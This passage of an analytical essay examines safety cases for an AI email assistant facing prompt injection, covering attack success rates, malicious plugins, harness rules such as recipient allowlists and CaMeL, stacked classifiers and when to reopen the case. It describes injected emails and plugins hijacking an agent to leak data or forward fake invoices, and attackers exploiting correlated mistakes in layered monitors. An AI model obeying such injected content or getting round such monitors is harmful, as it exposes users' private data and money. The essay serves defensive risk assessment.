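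The real chance could be lower because some targets are harder to attack than others. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised that to 78.6% rather than to near certainty. The business could also block senders whose emails repeatedly trigger its filter, though an attacker could switch addresses. If the attacker learned from each failure, the resistance claim would fail too.

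**The attacker supplies a plugin.** This invalidates the access claim. Reviewing plugins may not prevent it, since attackers have altered trusted extensions after people installed them. A plugin's code can act without the model's cooperation, so the 300 test scenarios become irrelevant. The damage claim may also fail, because the approval rule covers messages the assistant sends but not connections the plugin opens. The $20,000 estimate covers only emails, so the business would need a separate estimate for plugins, with evidence about how it isolates them from the mailbox and the internet.

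### Resisting an injection or limiting the damage

The resistance claim is about the model, while the damage claim is about what the harness lets a hijacked model do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the standard way to enforce such limits, a reference monitor, as a trusted component that approves or rejects every request according to a policy. They argue that a language model can't be a firm foundation for a reference monitor because nobody can prove that it will always apply the policy correctly.

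A fixed rule in the harness doesn't become weaker when the attacker gets more attempts, a better search algorithm or the model's weights. If the assistant can write only to addresses on a list, no wording of an email will make it write to another one. But the rule has to cover every way of sending data out, and the attacker must not be able to edit the list. The list also has to suit the user's work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the permissions an agent needs change with each task, so no developer can fix them all in advance.

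One design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program before the agent acts. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. The email assistant could have a rule against sending private messages to an address that appeared only in a stranger's email. The approach works best with tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". Rules are much harder to write for an agent that controls a browser through clicks and keystrokes, because a click can mean almost anything.

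A simpler approach is to avoid giving an agent all three of the capabilities that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an email agent could read only messages from trusted senders, have access to less of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Limiting senders assumes that attackers can't take over a trusted account. The approach protects mainly against leaks, and limiting recipients wouldn't have stopped the fake invoices that agents were meant to forward to a colleague.

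An approval rule relies on the user as well as the harness. If an attacker can choose the wording of the message the user sees, the rule needs its own test with real users.

The two claims also support each other. With a 1% success rate, the business in the example could tolerate an average loss of $25,000 per successful injection. If it assumed that every injection succeeded, it could tolerate only $250. An assistant that just sorts newsletters might meet that limit, but one that handles contracts almost certainly wouldn't. The safety case for most useful assistants will therefore need some evidence that the model resists attacks, even if there are strict rules around the model.

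Combining safeguards may reduce risk less than their separate results suggest. The browser safeguards in Anthropic's tests combine probes on incoming content with a classifier that checks the agent's actions, and Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently. If one layer misses 20% of attacks and the other misses 10%, only 2% get through when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% get through when every attack that fools the better layer also fools the other. An attacker might learn to exploit mistakes in both layers, so the combination is evidence of resistance but doesn't set a fixed limit on damage.

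### When to reopen the case

Clymer and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". The developer they describe keeps paying the red team after release and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers could. If the tests predict that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

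Other events should also prompt a review. Christodorescu and colleagues say that a security assessment holds only for a given set of components, and that a change to the trusted parts or to the boundary around them requires a new one. AISI includes new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that call for fresh tests. For the email assistant, the business could link each event to the claim it threatens:

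- **A new model, or a new fallback model:** resistance.
- **A new plugin, tool or permission:** access and damage.
- **A published attack on the product, or an advertisement for one:** resistance, and probably exposure.
- **A rise in the number of injected emails:** exposure.
- **A successful attack or a near miss:** whichever claims implied that it wouldn't happen.

Model updates alone would reopen the safety case often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than six weeks later. A business that can't repeat its tests this often could stay on an older version for as long as the developer supports it, or rely more on limits in the harness.

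The one-month rule is too slow for injections. Clymer and colleagues justify it with a simulation in which a new jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because each attempt needs a lot of work. An email attack has no such delay. If somebody published an injection that works half the time, and criminals sent the business 100 copies in the following month, 50 would succeed and the business would lose $1 million before the deadline.

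The business therefore needs to be able to disable the assistant's email sending within hours, even if a proper fix takes weeks. Google has something similar for Workspace. Gavish says engineers can change fixed rules, such as those on links and user confirmation, faster than they can retrain a model.

### Does a safety case only certify the past?

Tests with known attacks may show only that an agent would have withstood past attackers, and current practice gives this objection some support. Google tests Workspace with a catalogue of known attacks and generated variants of them. The automated attacker that Anthropic used on its Chrome extension tries and combines techniques known to be effective. Neither method is likely to find an entirely new kind of attack, and the results from the stronger coding attacker showed how quickly a reassuring number can become outdated.

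A safety case can cover future risk to some extent. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer forecasts risk a month ahead and checks what would happen if every safeguard failed at once. Limits in the harness can also cover attacks nobody has invented yet. For example, a rule about email recipients blocks a new injection as reliably as an old one, provided the attacker still has to go through the assistant's email tool.

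But the forecast assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people attack, which is probably the weakest part of the argument for injections. If attackers now make few attempts because most fail, a working method would lead to more attempts, and the exposure and resistance claims would fail together. The business should test that combination instead of changing one assumption at a time. A new route into the agent would be harder to plan for, because the access claim lists only the routes that somebody has thought of.

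Assuming the worst about everything isn't practical either. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf", and they describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A business could instead give a range for each uncertain number and see which ones change the decision. Here, the expected loss passes the $25,000 limit once the success rate exceeds 1.25%, so even a small error in the resistance estimate could change the decision.
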